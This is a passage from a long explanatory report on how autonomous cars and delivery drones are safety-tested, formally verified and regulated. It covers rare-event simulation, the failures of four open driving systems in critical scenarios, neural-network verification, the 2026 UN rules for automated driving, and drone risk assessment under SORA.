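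In a longer scenario, the weights of successive events multiply. If a generator changes the behaviour of several vehicles at every time step, some runs have weights millions of times larger than others, and a few runs dominate the result. Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Their simulated drivers deviate from normal behaviour only at critical moments, so most steps keep a weight of one. A neural network learns which deviation to make. Because critical moments are rare, the researchers removed uneventful moments from its training data and joined up what remained.

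A real automated car drove on highway and urban test tracks, reacting to simulated traffic as if the vehicles were there. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the lower figure, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to 275,000. But the speed-up reduces only the error due to chance, so it can't correct a traffic model that is wrong about how people drive.

Other researchers have worked on how to choose which situations to test. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends it to sequences of decisions. Test traffic designed around a simplified stand-in for the car may miss situations that are dangerous for the car itself, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) concentrates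 on learning the critical situations in which the stand-in and the car perform differently. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a map of risk around the car to give a learning system feedback throughout a run instead of only when there is a crash.

### Tests of four open driving systems

In 2024, Li and colleagues calculated the hardest situations that a car could still handle, rather than estimating a crash rate. They then checked whether four freely available driving systems handled those situations: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu; Autoware, an open-source project; and the autopilots built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators.

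Each test put the car in one of four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road at a yield sign, or crossing at traffic lights. In all but the traffic-light tests, a second car approached on a conflicting path at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A third vehicle stood in the tested car's lane beyond the conflict point and limited the room ahead.

For a merge, the calculation starts from the time t that the car needs to reach the main road if it accelerates. The approaching car travels at speed v in the meantime and must then still have room to brake, which takes a distance B(v). Merging is certainly possible if the approaching car is at least this far away:

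x = vt + B(v)

If Apollo is 17.3 metres from the main road and moving at 10 metres per second, it needs about 1.6 seconds to get there. In that time the other car covers 36 metres. It needs another 59 metres or so to stop, so the critical distance is 95 metres. A similar formula gives the room needed behind the third vehicle. The researchers varied both distances from 0 to 320 metres, at first in steps of 40 metres and then in finer steps wherever the verdict changed.

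They ran 14,506 tests and found defects in 3,962, or 27 per cent. The defects were 1,405 collisions, 1,678 violations of traffic rules without a collision, 667 software failures and 212 cases in which the car stopped partway through a lane change and blocked the other car.

| System | Tests | Defects: merging | Defects: lane change | Defects: yield sign | Defects: traffic lights | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
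| Apollo | 4,654 | 1% | 33% | 55% | 28% | 23 |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 18% | 0% | 39% | 17% | 184 |
| Carla | 3,294 | 9% | 18% | 47% | 0% | 395 |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 32% | 10% | 58% | 100% | 803 |

Most of the faults occurred when a system switched from waiting to moving. LGSVL's autopilot, for example, often started across a junction, braked when the light turned yellow and stopped in the middle. Li and colleagues point out that the systems could have avoided these faults by waiting until it was safe to go. Waiting can also hide a weakness, though. Autoware never changed lanes in any of the 381 tests, so it has a perfect record for lane changes.

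The researchers chose difficult cases and added more of them near the failures, so the percentages depend on the grid and do not show how often these systems would fail on a road. But the simulator gave the systems the exact position of every vehicle, so the failures cannot be blamed on perception. This supports Sifakis's view that planning is a serious weakness, even though none of the accidents described earlier began with a bad plan.

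*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to four systems that learn to drive from sensor data: Transfuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive. All four had accidents or other safety problems, including leaving the road and taking the wrong route. The study also tested them on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark with longer and more varied drives. The benchmark missed hazards that the critical tests had exposed, and it did not distinguish accidents the car could have avoided from unavoidable ones.

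That distinction matters because it is easy to create a test that no driving software could pass. If a simulated driver swerves into the car from two metres away, testers learn nothing about the car's software from the collision. Li and colleagues' survey of test methods cites an analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous scenarios. The surrounding vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 accidents it generated. They were also at fault in all 1,109 accidents generated by another method, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed.

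### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

The strangest result of the 2024 tests came when Apollo had to merge from a standstill with another car approaching from 90 metres away. When the vehicle ahead was 5 to 30 metres beyond the merging point, Apollo merged safely. At 35 to 85 metres, Apollo waited. At 90 metres or more, where it had the most room, Apollo pulled out too late and hit the side of the approaching car.

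Engineers normally expect a system that copes with a hard case to cope with an easier one of the same kind. Li and colleagues call a driving system *rational* if it meets this expectation, and worst-case testing depends on this property. Suppose testers try 17 values for each of two distances, giving 289 combinations. If more room never hurts, every combination with more room than a passing one is also safe, so testers only have to find the boundary between passing and failing. This takes at most 33 tests if they follow the boundary across the grid. If the system isn't rational, a pass shows only that it can handle that particular combination.

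Even all 289 tests might not be enough, because failures can occur between grid points. At a yield sign, LGSVL's autopilot collided from a standstill when the other car started 45.0 or 45.6 metres away. At 44.4 and 46.3 metres, it broke a traffic rule but did not crash. The band of collisions is therefore less than 2 metres wide, and placing the other car at random within 320 metres would put it in that band less than once in 160 attempts.

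Tests are ranked from hard to easy by what a car could do. A safe manoeuvre that is available when the gap is small is also available when the gap is large. But the driving software may choose a different one, and Apollo chose a worse one. Li and colleagues' 2025 tests of eight open systems found that most of them could pass a harder test and still fail an easier one.

Most also lacked a related property, *determinacy*. A determinate system that completes a manoeuvre from its starting point can also complete it from any state along the way. Apollo's braking isn't determinate. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and during that stop it slows to 15 metres per second with 20.4 metres left. Yet if it starts braking at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres, because its braking force builds up gradually. A tester who restarted the scene from that point with the brakes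 released would therefore see a crash. This seems less worrying than the failed merge, since including the braking force in the description of the car's state would remove the contradiction. But a tester still can't split a long manoeuvre into short ones without knowing how the software works.

Nobody appears to have published tests of this property on a commercial robotaxi. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that companies build their systems much more carefully, but reply that their findings agree with what happens on real roads. Their results give the objection some support, because the Carla and LGSVL autopilots, which mainly provide traffic for simulations, collided in 16 per cent of their tests, compared with 3 per cent for Apollo and Autoware, which developers have used in real vehicles.

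The companies' own simulations do not settle the matter. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported on their reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the sequence, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These are good results in hard cases, but each reconstruction tests only one combination of conditions, and Apollo's merge shows why the cases around it need testing too.

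### Do simulated results hold on the road?

A simulator can model tyres, sensors, delays or people incorrectly, and running more simulations makes its estimates more precise without correcting those errors. If the simulated crash rate is one per million kilometres, and a fault that the simulator doesn't reproduce causes ten more over the same distance, the true rate is 11 times the estimate.

Few researchers have published direct comparisons of simulated and real tests, and most of those are small. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues tested the Apollo driving software with simulated pedestrians in the LGSVL simulator, then repeated selected cases with a real car on a Californian test track. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93 per cent were also safe on the track, and 62.5 per cent of the unsafe cases were also unsafe there.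 A simulator this accurate is very useful for finding faults, since most of the failures it predicts are real. But it can't establish that a system fails only once in a million encounters if about 7 per cent of the cases it classes as safe turn out to be unsafe.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Andrea Stocco, Brian Pulfer and Paolo Tonella compared a small physical car with a detailed digital copy. Although the copy was faithful, its results did not always carry over to the car. The team did identify kinds of test that did not need a physical run. Simulating people's behaviour is a separate problem. Xintao Yan and colleagues reported in 2023 that a neural network trained on recordings of a busy roundabout in Michigan could closely reproduce the crash rate there. This is encouraging for importance sampling, but they first had to collect detailed data at the site.

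For drones, much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from aerodynamics. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone, Swift, in simulation. They corrected the simulator with data from about 50 seconds of real flight, and Swift then won 15 of 25 races against human champions. A small amount of real data can therefore close much of the gap for one drone on one course, but a delivery drone flies in changing wind over places that nobody has measured in such detail.

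Testers can also start from a real flight. In 2023, Sajad Khatiri, Sebastiano Panichella and Paolo Tonella used a program that reproduces a logged drone flight in a simulator and then changes the obstacles slightly. Some of the variations led to crashes. This method keeps the simulation close to a real flight, but it only tests situations similar to those in the log. There seem to be no public figures comparing simulated and real crash rates for a robotaxi fleet or a delivery drone service.

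### What a proof needs

For a simple machine, engineers can do better than test. Take an automatic shuttle on its own track, at distance d from the end and moving at speed v. Its brakes always slow it at rate b. It can stop in time as long as

d ≥ v² / 2b

The controller checks this condition every T seconds. It allows the shuttle to keep its speed or accelerate only if the condition will still hold at the next check. Otherwise it brakes. While the shuttle brakes for T seconds, it travels vT − ½bT², and its stopping distance v²/2b shrinks by the same amount, so the condition stays true. If the condition holds at the start, it therefore holds after any number of cycles, which no amount of testing could establish.

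The proof works because two numbers describe everything that matters, the rule is fixed, the brakes are reliable and the requirement can be written in one line. Driverless cars do not fully meet any of these conditions.

The hardest part of a formal proof is completing the requirements. A proof covers only the requirements that engineers wrote down, so a car proven never to hit the vehicle ahead could still drive past a stopped school bus. Engineers must also specify how the system should balance competing goals, which Harel and Marron doubt anyone can do in advance.

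Learned components often have no specification. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is within 20 metres" is precise once the software has a list of pedestrians, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. If engineers could, they would have little need to train a network to recognise pedestrians. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, discusses this problem.

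### Four cars that wait forever

A proof about one car may also fail to hold for several, as with the four cars stuck at a four-way stop because each yields to the one on its right. With three cars, one has nobody on its right, so it goes first and the others follow in turn. A check of every case with one, two or three cars would therefore miss the deadlock, which requires a fourth.

Engineers can easily check a system of four cars because there are few combinations of states to consider. A city has no fixed number of cars, so a proof would have to cover every number. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can always decide whether a system of n identical agents is correct for every n, even if each agent is very simple. Because n agents can act as n cells of a computer's memory, one can build a system that reaches a forbidden state for some n exactly when a given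 program eventually stops. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

The theorem rules out a universal method, but proofs about particular kinds of system are still possible, and traffic is well suited to them. Road rules make each vehicle responsible for a stretch of free space. If every vehicle stays safe within its own space, no two collide, however many there are. Marius Bozga and Sifakis developed a proof along these lines in *Safe by Design Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). The proof assumes that each vehicle drives safely in every basic situation, which the four open systems failed to do.

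Such a proof also covers safety more easily than progress. The four waiting cars satisfy it perfectly, since none of them will ever hit another. To get them moving, designers could add chance. Suppose each car edges forward with a probability of one in four every second, and goes if it is the only one to do so. The chance that exactly one car moves is

4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.42

so the first car leaves after about 2.4 seconds on average. Engineers could then prove that the deadlock will end with probability 1, though they can't put a firm limit on how long it lasts. The solution also requires the cars to depart from the strict rule.

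### Proofs that assume the learned parts are correct

Because perception lacks a specification, the "relative verification" that Sifakis and Harel propose assumes that perception is correct. The value of such a proof depends on how much it assumes.

If a formal proof assumes that perception is right in every tenth-of-a-second cycle, it relies on 36,000 correct cycles an hour. Meeting Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour from the proof alone would require perception to be wrong no more than once in 3.6 trillion cycles, a reliability far beyond that of any camera network.

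A proof that assumes less is harder to write but more useful. Engineers might assume only that the car detects each obstacle at least once in any five cycles, and allow an extra half-second for its response. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels another 7 metres in that time. If the detector misses an obstacle in one cycle out of 100, and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is one in 10 billion. But misses are often not independent. For example, Uber's software failed to classify the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian for more than five seconds.

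Engineers can now also prove some facts about neural networks themselves. Many networks are built from units that output either zero or a simple linear function of their inputs. A tiny network shows how a proof works. Let x be the distance to an obstacle in tens of metres, and let the network brake with strength

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 3 − x)

The strength must be at least 1.5 whenever the obstacle is within 20 metres, which means x lies between 0 and 2. A rough calculation that bounds each unit separately gives at least 0 for the first and at least 1 for the second. This guarantees a total of only 1, which is too low to prove the requirement. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 1. When x is below 1, the first unit is 0 and the second is at least 2. When x is above 1, the two units add up to exactly 2. The total is at least 2 in both cases, so the requirement holds.

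A verifier may have to consider two cases for every unit in a neural network. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for experimental networks designed to replace the large tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. For example, they proved that networks would never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder was straight ahead and approaching.

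Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, usually proving that small changes to the pixels of a given image won't change the network's answer. This helps against noise and some attacks, but it covers only images that differ slightly from ones someone has already labelled, so it would miss a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. For such cases, engineers still have to estimate from recorded driving how often perception breaks the assumption in the proof, and the rarer the failures, the more driving they need.

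## How do regulators decide what such systems may do?

Tests and proofs leave some doubt about every autonomous system, and regulators have to decide whether it may operate anyway. They categorize cars mainly by who is in charge. The United Nations, for example, says its regulation on driver assistance covers systems whose drivers "always remain responsible" and must watch the road permanently. Different rules apply once the system does all the driving.

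This division helps settle who is liable after a crash, but it doesn't measure how hard the task is. A shuttle that circles a private campus at 15 kilometres an hour and a robotaxi in central San Francisco can both be SAE level 4.

### Scales that measure difficulty

In 2003, a working group led by the US standards institute NIST began developing a scale called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). It rates an unmanned vehicle on mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. Testers look at factors such as the number of subtasks, the terrain and how often an operator has to step in.

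Combining the ratings into one number loses most of the information. Suppose testers give a crop-spraying drone 3 for its mission, 2 for its environment and 9 for independence, and give a rescue robot that often needs its operator 6, 7 and 1. Both average 4.7, although their ratings differ widely. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when the focus should be on how the computer and its operator work together.

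A formula from Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), multiplies a measure of the goals a system achieves by a measure of the uncertainty under which it achieves them:

L = M(goals) × M(uncertainty)

Alternatively, one can divide the measure of the goals by a measure of the outside help the system needs. Antsaklis applied both versions to the SAE levels, setting the measure of the goals at 10 throughout.

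| SAE level | Uncertainty handled | Autonomy (goals × uncertainty) | Help needed | Autonomy (goals ÷ help) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

Level 4 is four-fifths of the way to full autonomy in the first version and one-twentieth of the way in the second. Antsaklis chose the values for uncertainty and help to illustrate the formula rather than measuring them, so the table can't show which version is more accurate. The second version seems to support Sifakis and Harel's claim of a large gap between levels 4 and 5, but only because the value assigned to the help needed falls from 2 to 0.1 between those levels.

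Two proposals for AI agents in general, including software agents, also take difficulty into account. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI describe how "agentic" a system is by the complexity of its goals and environment, its adaptability, and how far it acts without supervision, but they offer no way to score these. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its environment), goal complexity and generality. They profiled several systems, including the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's robotaxi.

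No regulator appears to have approved or refused a vehicle based on any of these scales, probably because the scales measure difficulty rather than danger. A soccer robot has a harder task than an airport shuttle but is much less likely to kill anyone. Regulators mostly want to know what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and what the manufacturer has done about it.

### The UN rules for automated cars

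On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries check cars in different ways. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, describes both. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of car before sale, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. The other version, a *global technical regulation*, sets the same technical requirements for countries to write into their own law, including countries that let manufacturers certify their own cars.

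A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. The global technical regulation is only loosely binding. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it can't adopt the text only has to notify the forum in writing and state the cause.

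The rules contain few pass/fail tests for cars. Japan's representative explained this to the forum, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules rely more on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, a written safety case, and monitoring after the cars are in service. This makes sense because no authority could write a test for each of thousands of rare events, and a manufacturer could tune its software to any fixed list of tests.

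The car must still meet general requirements for its behaviour, which Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists in its comments on the draft. The car must detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic rules, react properly to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. It must do this in normal driving, in critical situations and when something fails, and must reach a minimal risk condition when necessary. The requirements are the same for a modular design and a single neural network, which is presumably what Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, means by "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

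Basic definitions were still in dispute a month before the vote. The group Sentient Futures proposed that "other road users" include animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in the same detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the question.

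### What a safety case is

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, which the manufacturer divides into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. For a robotaxi, part of it might look like this:

- Main claim: the car is acceptably safe on Austin's streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour.
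  - The car stops for school buses and stays stopped.
    - It recognises active bus signals (evidence: 5,000 recorded encounters).
    - No other goal makes it drive on (evidence: 2,000 simulated encounters).
  - Staff notice quickly if either claim stops being true (evidence: records of past alerts).

An assessor can then challenge the weak points. For instance, the simulated encounters support the claim about other goals only for the software release that the engineers simulated. The release that caused Waymo's school bus recall changed the car's forecasts, so it would have invalidated that evidence even though it left the rule about buses unchanged.

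A safety case written to justify a decision already made is much less useful. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had reduced the work to paperwork. Consumer Reports warns of a similar "documentation exercise" for driverless cars if no independent party checks the manufacturer's argument.

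Two standards help manufacturers decide what the argument should cover. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise even when every component works as specified, as in the Cruise crash. Engineers who follow it look for design shortcomings and the conditions that trigger them, such as a camera that cannot detect a traffic light against the low sun. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then redesign the system or restrict its use to address the known hazards, and keep testing until they can argue that few unknown ones remain. Engineers can't learn from the standard how many hazards remain unknown, but a Good-Turing estimate from fleet records might give them some idea.

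UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products more widely. Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case and lists at length the topics it must address, but sets no minimum level of safety. Manufacturers must also define indicators that would show, once the product is in service, whether a claim in the safety case is false. If the case relies on the car missing one active school bus signal in 10,000, and the fleet misses three in its first 2,000, the argument has failed even if nobody was hurt.

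### How safe is a careful driver?

The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The company behind an authorised car is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for the driving while the system is in control. In June 2025 the government announced pilot services for spring 2026 and planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

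This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, but nobody knows how often careful drivers crash, so a regulator can't just compare a system's crash rate with theirs. Consumer Reports argues that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria.

An older rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, sets such a criterion for one situation, in which another car cuts in. It describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the cut-in and 0.75 seconds to react, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The automated car must avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided.

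Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and another car cuts in at 40. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. With the model driver, it shrinks by 6.4 metres before braking starts, 2.9 metres while the brakes build up, and 0.7 metres under full braking. The automated car must therefore avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 10 metres when the other car cuts in. If the gap is 8 metres, a collision would count as unpreventable under the regulation.

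Modeling a careful human driver works well for cut-ins because speeds and distances describe them almost completely. How long that driver would wait for a hesitant pedestrian is much harder to model, as is whether she would have noticed that a collision in the next lane could throw someone into her path. An automated car can also react in less than 1.15 seconds, so a standard based on a human driver may be too lenient.

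With a numerical target for the whole system, regulators don't need to model individual situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. As adopted, it suggested an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its system meets this limit, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. No company could drive that far before approval, so regulators can't use the target as a test, though it can guide a safety case.

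### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not the ability to drive. NHTSA does not approve the driving software, but it can require a recall if it later finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Some states also require permits, and California suspended Cruise's in 2023.

This approach depends on NHTSA learning about problems. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes, and in 2026 it sought to continue the requirement for three years while demanding less of companies and focusing more on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include more details, such as the miles driven, whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote assistant was involved. Because the requirement covers only crashes, companies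 do not have to report under it when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

China has chosen an approval system with more detailed requirements. Its representative told the UN forum that the national standard builds on the draft global rules and adds provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published the standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars and lorries with level 3 or 4 automation, and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

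Under the Chinese standard, if the person in a level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This closes much of the loophole in SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition. But the Cruise robotaxi was heading for the roadside when it dragged a woman underneath it, so even a more precise stopping rule depends on the car correctly detecting what has happened.

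### One delivery flight, scored

Drone regulators rely more on scores, but these mainly measure possible harm. In the EU, an operator whose flights fall outside the lowest-risk category usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The common method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

Suppose a drone two metres wide delivers medicines at 30 metres per second, 100 metres above a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the operator works through these steps:

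1. *Ground risk.* A table gives class 6 for a drone up to 3 metres wide, at up to 35 metres per second, over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre.
2. *Mitigations.* The operator shows that most people below are indoors, which lowers the class by one, and that a parachute would soften a crash, which lowers it by another. The result is class 4.
3. *Air risk.* Low-level uncontrolled airspace over a built-up area is class c, on a scale from a (hardly any other aircraft) to d (such as the airspace around a major airport).
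4. *Assurance level.* A second table combines class 4 on the ground with class c in the air and gives level IV out of six.
5. *Requirements.* The level determines how strong the evidence must be for the drone's design, maintenance and crew training. The operator must also show that the drone will stay inside its planned area.

The tables can produce odd incentives. Without the parachute, the ground class would be 5, but the assurance level would still be IV because of the air risk. If the operator also showed that few aircraft use the airspace, lowering the air class to b, the parachute would reduce the level to III.

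Level IV corresponds to losing control of the drone about once in 10,000 flight hours. That sounds high, but most crashes would hurt nobody. If a crash endangers anyone within an area of 65 square metres, the suburb has on average 0.13 people in that area. If shelter and the parachute each cut the danger tenfold, the expected number of deaths is

0.0001 × 0.13 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

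which is about one in 8 million hours. The operator needs only 30,000 hours without a loss of control to support the rate of one in 10,000, and 50 drones flying four hours a day would complete them in five months. SORA makes the evidence attainable because a drone operator can choose to fly over fewer people. A robotaxi has to drive among them.

The score depends little on how difficult the drone's decisions are. A new crane on the route doesn't change the number of people below or aircraft nearby, so Amazon's flights would have had the same assurance level on the morning its drones hit a crane as on a day with no crane there.

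### The American rule for longer flights

Under the current US rule for small drones, most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes it as a move from a patchwork of waivers to performance-based requirements. The proposed rule would not allow drones to carry people.

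The proposal makes flying easier mainly by restricting where drones go. They would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA's 2025 text would also change the right-of-way rules so that a drone must yield to aircraft that broadcast their position but has right of way over many that don't. This makes it much easier for the drone to detect the aircraft it must avoid, since receiving a signal is simpler than spotting a small aeroplane. But it moves some of the risk to pilots without transmitters, who would have to spot and avoid a drone that is very hard to see.

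On 3 December 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review, with a deadline later that month.

### Approval before deployment or correction afterwards?

If regulators act only after deployment, the first people to encounter a fault have no protection from it, and every car in the fleet may have the same fault. Requiring approval before deployment also lets someone other than the manufacturer decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones.

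Regulators have to judge a new driving system before it has driven enough miles for them to measure its death rate. If the cars are safer than human drivers, some people will also die during the review who would have lived had the cars already been in use.

Whether requiring a review before deployment saves lives depends on how safe the system is. Suppose a fleet would drive a billion miles a year, over which human drivers would be involved in about 11 deaths. Suppose also that a thorough review takes a year and reliably distinguishes safe systems from dangerous ones. If the system is twice as safe as human drivers, waiting for the review leads to about 5.5 more deaths. If it is twice as dangerous, deploying it without review leads to about 11 more deaths a year until someone corrects the fault.

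If correction takes three months, about 2.7 lives are lost, and skipping the review is better on average if the system has more than a one in three chance of being the safe kind. If correction takes two years, about 22 lives are lost, and that chance has to exceed 80 per cent. The case for correcting faults afterwards therefore depends on how quickly the regulator can detect them.

Deaths alone would not reveal the fault in three months. Over 250 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 2.7 deaths and the dangerous cars in about 5.5, so four deaths would be unsurprising for either group. Regulators also need to notice minor events. The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical occurrences promptly and wider trends periodically, which should reveal more than crash reports would.

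Approval can be too slow for software that keeps changing. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems in cars don't learn on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate before sending out the update. But if a company releases software every month and an authority takes three months to review it, each release is out of date before the review ends. The UN rules partly address this by requiring audits of how the manufacturer manages changes. This is quicker, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise which changes matter, which Waymo failed to do before its school bus recall.

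A regulator can also limit deployment to a few cars or one city while evidence accumulates, which reduces the harm from a bad system and the delay to a good one. Motoring groups seem to accept that approval is provisional. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

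### Which rules address which difficulty?

| Rule | Limits of perception | Rare events | Conflicts between goals | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for cars (2026) | Car must detect relevant objects within its operating limits | Critical and failure situations; reports from service | Traffic rules, priority vehicles, no unreasonable disruption | Audits and monitoring |
| UK Act (2024) | Careful and competent driver | Same standard; official incident investigations | Same standard | Authorisation can be suspended or withdrawn |
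| US rules for cars | Recall if a defect emerges | Crash reports, then recall | Recall if a defect emerges | No approval of driving software; recall |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Builds on the UN draft | Detailed rules for a safe stop | Builds on the UN draft | Builds on the UN draft |
| SORA (drones) | Requirements for avoiding aircraft | Limits the harm from a crash | Hardly addressed | Significant changes need a new assessment |
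| Part 108 (proposed, drones) | Other aircraft broadcast their position | Height limit and approved boundaries | Right-of-way rules only | FAA oversight of operators |
| ISO 21448 | Central subject | Search for unknown hazards | Covered if a hazard results | Monitoring in service |
| UL 4600 | Safety case must address it | Safety case must address them | Safety case must address them | Indicators that a claim has failed |

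Regulators are least specific about conflicts between goals, probably because nobody has agreed on the right answers. Under the UN rules, for example, a car stuck behind a double-parked van has to obey the solid line and also avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic. Crossing the line may break the first requirement, and waiting for an hour breaks the second. In September, experts were still revising the UN's guidance on how to interpret the rules, according to session reports from GlobalAutoRegs. Unless that guidance settles the question, each manufacturer has to decide how long its car should wait and defend the choice in its safety case.
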